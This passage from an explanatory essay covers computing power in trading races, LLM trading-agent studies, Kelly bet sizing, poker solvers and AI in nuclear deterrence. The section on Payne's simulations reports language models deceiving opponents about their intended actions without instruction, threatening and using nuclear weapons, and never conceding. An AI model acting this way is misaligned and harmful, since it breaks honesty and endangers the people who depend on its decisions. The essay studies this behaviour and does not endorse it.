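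The winners didn't need to predict the future better than the losers, because the news was public, the price had already moved elsewhere, and the only calculation was a subtraction. About a fifth of the races lost money within a second, so they carried some risk, but racing was very different from ordinary forecasting. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, who helped run the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying his firm was right 50.75% of the time. An observer would need about 18,000 equal bets to distinguish that record from coin tossing with reasonable confidence.

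The fastest trader wins the race, so if Bob and Carol both make their systems twice as fast, Bob still wins the same £10. In 2015 Budish and two other economists, Peter Cramton and John Shim, published a study of one such trade, between futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that follows the same index. As traders spent money on speed, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed.

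The profit from being fastest also depends on the exchange's rules. An exchange could collect orders for a fraction of a second and then process them together. Bob and Carol would then have to compete by offering Ann a better price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The winning firms' machines would lose most of their value, even though they would be just as fast.

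### Language models as traders and gamblers

Profiting from a forecast is harder than making one, because market prices already reflect other people's forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance and a contract that pays £1 if it happens costs 70p, even someone who knows the exact probability gains nothing on average by buying it. Language models now forecast about as well as the best people in tournaments, but most of the models lost money in the trials of 2025 and 2026.

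In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. After 57 days, each had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost about 1% on average in a month on Polymarket, where they could choose from every contract on the site. A version of Grok made money on 71.4% of its settled bets there but finished down 1.85%, which can happen when wins are small and losses large. GLM-4.7 made money on only 10.5% of its settled bets and finished almost level.

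Zhang and colleagues found that neither heavier computation nor more web searching was associated with better returns. This is weak evidence about compute, because the six models they compared differ in almost everything else.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, reports on 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Only 16.2% finished ahead, and the median account kept about 49% of its stake. Trading costs caused some of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an account that bought and resold its entire holdings fifteen times at unchanged prices would have lost about half its money to fees. The researchers run the platform and had reason to prefer better results, which makes these figures easier to believe.

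All the accounts used the same language model, but their owners gave it different settings and instructions. On one day, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. A program gains less from finding an underpriced asset when more than a thousand copies of the program have also found it.

A good forecaster can also go broke by betting too much. The usual guide to bet size is the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of the bettor's money. On a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, a bettor who believes the chance of winning is *p* should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of their money. If Ann's true chance of winning each such bet is 55%, she should stake 10% of her money each time. The table shows what £100 becomes after 55 wins and 45 losses if she overestimates her chances.

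| Ann's estimate of her chance of winning | Share staked on each bet | £100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | £165 |
| 60% | 20% | £99 |
| 65% | 30% | £20 |
| 70% | 40% | £1 |

Ann picks equally good bets in every row. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) examined this problem by calculating what forecasts from 18 models, each covering at least 600 past events on Kalshi and Polymarket, would have earned under several ways of choosing stakes. For the stronger models, only a rule derived from the Brier score reliably produced a profit. The bets were hypothetical, but the results suggest that some of the models' forecasts contained information that the prices did not reflect.

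*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find good bets and size them. The models bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using decades of match statistics and the odds bookmakers had actually offered. They could write their own prediction software and revise it after every round. Only three of 25 runs made money, and the best model lost 8% on average. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which a bettor must overcome to make a profit. But the rules let a model bet just a penny on each round of matches, so a model that found no good bets could have finished the season with nearly all its money.

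Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter built a successful computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong. He corrected many of the system's errors by combining its probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. He also staked less than the Kelly criterion recommended, in case the system was overconfident. Benter was betting mostly against people without such a system, so his success also shows how much it matters to have one when opponents don't.

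### How much of a trading result is luck?

The Grok model in Zhang and colleagues' study was up 15.5% after less than four weeks of trading on Kalshi but finished down 20.0%. Anyone judging it in early February would have concluded that it was a successful trader.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the role of luck by running the same models repeatedly through replays of the 2020, 2022 and 2026 stock markets. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random choices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

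Wang also calculated how much each run would have earned from its exposure to the market and to broad styles of investing alone, such as a preference for fast-growing companies. Investors treat the remaining return, called alpha, as the sign of skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. When Wang compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same industry, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better.

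Replays of past markets can easily make a program look better than it is. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good headlines and bet against them after bad ones. When the replay matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When the replay showed each headline only after publication, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, too late to trade at that day's price. Models can also remember how past prices moved. When asked about stock movements in 2022 without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna named the right direction 75% of the time.

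Live trading avoids both problems but gives few results to judge by. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported promising results from two months of live trading, including a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 for one program trading Tesla shares. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the variability of that return. A ratio of 1 over many years is usually considered good. Wang found that the 95% interval for this ratio was typically 3.9 wide after about a year. After two months it would be about 9.5 wide, so a ratio of 6.47 is much less impressive than it sounds, especially when it is the best of several results.

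Rankings from one contest don't always hold in the next. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* describes Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 until November 3, 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes six weeks of currency trading in which Qwen was again among the leaders, but DeepSeek was among the heaviest losers. The markets differed, and the versions of the models may have too, so neither contest is strong evidence of which model trades better.

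More calculation helps a trader only if it changes what the trader does. Barton and colleagues also ran a group of programs that traded with borrowed funds, mostly using imaginary money. In 45% of the decisions to open a position, the program calculated how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position at a loss, but this didn't change how much it borrowed. Of the positions with this calculation, 5.8% were forcibly closed, compared with 1.2% of the rest, probably because programs planning something risky were more likely to mention the risk.

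### Poker after the solvers

Professional poker players have had solvers for longer than most traders have had language models. A solver is a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy for a situation the user describes. PioSOLVER, one of the first that ordinary players could buy, appeared in 2015 and ran on a home computer.

To study a hand, a player enters into a solver the shared cards, the size of the pot, a few possible bets and all the hands each side might hold. The solver calculates how often to bet, call or fold with each possible hand. Professionals compare these frequencies with what they did at the table and look for simple patterns they can remember, because nobody can memorize the answers for every combination of cards. Many also practice against software that scores each decision.

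The solver's advice depends on the hands the user enters. If Bob plays many more weak hands than Ann assumed, she gets an exact solution for a set of hands that doesn't match his. She can instead enter one of Bob's habits and have the solver compute the most profitable reply, with the usual risk of being exploited herself.

Solvers should narrow the skill gaps between players who study with them. In the endgame solved earlier, Ann could earn an extra 15p a hand because Bob called 80% of her bets. If Bob spent an afternoon with a solver, he would call half of them and Ann would no longer earn the extra 15p. Against someone who never studies, her advantage would remain or grow. It is hard to check whether solvers have had this effect across professional poker because the poker sites and the players own the records.

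One public match offers weak evidence that solvers have not made professionals equal. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Doug Polk, who had played Claudico in 2015, won about $1.2 million from Daniel Negreanu over 25,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. Both had prepared with solvers. The big blind was $400, so Polk won about 120 thousandths of a big blind per hand, not far below Libratus's 147. If luck played as large a part in each hand as it did in the Libratus match, the 95% margin of error would be about 170, so Polk's win could have been mostly luck.

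Online poker sites ban real-time assistance, which means consulting a solver or its stored answers during play. In 2020 GGPoker, one of the largest sites, closed accounts for breaking this rule and confiscated more than $1 million. The rule would hardly be necessary if professionals could learn to play like a solver by studying, so its existence implies that site operators think calculation during play still gives a substantial advantage. Modicum's gains from search also suggest that it does.

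If everyone at a table used a solver, though, nobody would gain much from it. In the long run, the players would roughly break even against each other and lose money to the fee that the site takes from each pot.

### Hiding and finding missiles

Governments can't stop an enemy from using computers in a war. The most dangerous possibility is that computers could find hidden nuclear weapons. A country that hides missiles on trucks and submarines expects some to survive a surprise attack, and its enemies hold back because those missiles could be fired in return. If AI could locate all the missiles, an enemy might strike first.

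Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could change nuclear deterrence greatly without making hidden forces easy to destroy, partly because the side hiding them can use AI too. Karadeniz (2025), in a review with the same title, singles out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine faked images, false radio signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Geist had made a similar case with Blumenthal in *Military Deception* (2019), where they asked whether deception was AI's "killer app".

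Suppose a country hides 50 missile launchers among 100,000 similar trucks. A sensor with good software recognizes 99% of the launchers but also mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers, so it flags nearly all the launchers and about 1,000 trucks. Checking the flagged vehicles with a second, equally accurate sensor would cut the false alarms to about ten, if its errors were independent of the first one's.

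An attacker who fears retaliation needs to find all 50 launchers. With one sensor that recognizes each launcher 99% of the time, the chance of that is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. If the attacker trusts only what both sensors recognize, it falls to about 37%. The hider can also build decoys that fool both sensors in the same way. With 500 decoys, the attacker has about 550 targets and no way to tell which 50 are real. More computing power would help only if the sensors could still record some difference between decoys and launchers.

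Geist's other reason, according to Karadeniz, is that limits on reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness unattainable. If 50 launchers could be in any of 1,000 hiding places, there are about 10<sup>85</sup> possible arrangements. This argument looks weaker than the one about deception, because Ataraxos plays Stratego well without listing every arrangement. But Ataraxos had millions of finished games to learn from, and a general has no comparable record for an enemy who has never fought this war before and may choose hiding places because they seem implausible.

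Other writers think the advantage is shifting to the searchers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces everywhere easier to find and destroy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

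The searchers' case is strongest over long periods. A decoy that passes for a launcher in a minute of satellite observation may not do so over a month of drone surveillance, because real launchers need crews, fuel and repairs. People could never look through all that footage, but software can, so in this respect abundant computing power favors the searchers.

The 1991 Gulf War offers some support for Geist's view. Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but investigators for the US Air Force's own survey of the war could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed a single one. The Iraqis used decoys and hid the launchers soon after firing. Sensors and software have improved enormously since then, so the episode shows only what deception could do against the technology of 1991.

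### Nuclear crises between language models

An attacker who found the missiles would still have to predict what the enemy's leaders would do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied this kind of prediction by having language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

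On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action had changed.

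The models deceived one another without being told to. Claude's milder actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust, but its actions of medium severity went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Opponents could see the record of these mismatches but didn't adjust.

The models also escalated readily. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a model chose it deliberately only once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly. After one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

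The forecasts were often fairly accurate until the opponent had a reason to change its behavior. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, GPT-5.2's threats on the second-to-last turn went further than its actions, and Gemini cited this habit when it forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then ordered a large nuclear strike, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had described GPT-5.2's past behavior correctly, but that behavior came from turns when GPT-5.2 could still wait.

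If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Deadlines therefore probably did make a difference, though Payne notes that they came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the result.

These games cannot show whether a model would predict a real government. Each forecast was about another language model trained on much the same kind of text, and Payne decided what the leaders knew, what they could do and what counted as winning. Real leaders answer to colleagues and voters, can propose things that no designer listed, and could die in a war they start. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne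 argues that such simulations are useful only when calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. There have been few nuclear crises to calibrate against, and nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes.

Payne also didn't vary how long the models could reason, so the games don't show whether more computing power would have improved the models' forecasts.

### Who gets the computers, and who tells

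In the poker and Stratego experiments, researchers ran the same program with and without extra search. Nobody has done the equivalent in a real market or a war. The firms that win races in London have fast hardware, but they also have private data links, space close to the exchange's machines and highly paid engineers. A poker player who spends more hours with a solver is probably also more serious about the game. Comparing winners with losers therefore overstates the effect of computing power, because some of the difference comes from talent, money and effort.

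Random assignment would solve only part of the problem. An exchange could give ten randomly chosen firms faster connections and measure how much more they earned, but much of that gain would come from the firms with slower connections. If every firm then got a faster connection, most of the measured benefit would disappear. The experiment would have to vary how many firms got faster connections as well as which ones.

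Secrecy distorts the evidence further. A trader who finds a profitable use for a language model loses money by explaining it, because others would copy the method and move the prices. Public trials may therefore make AI trading look worse than it is, while companies that sell trading programs have reason to advertise their best months. Aquilina and colleagues could count the races only because a regulator forced the exchange to hand over its messages. No regulator can force an army to hand over its records, and a government that had learned to track its enemy's missile launchers would keep quiet about it, because the enemy would then hide them differently.
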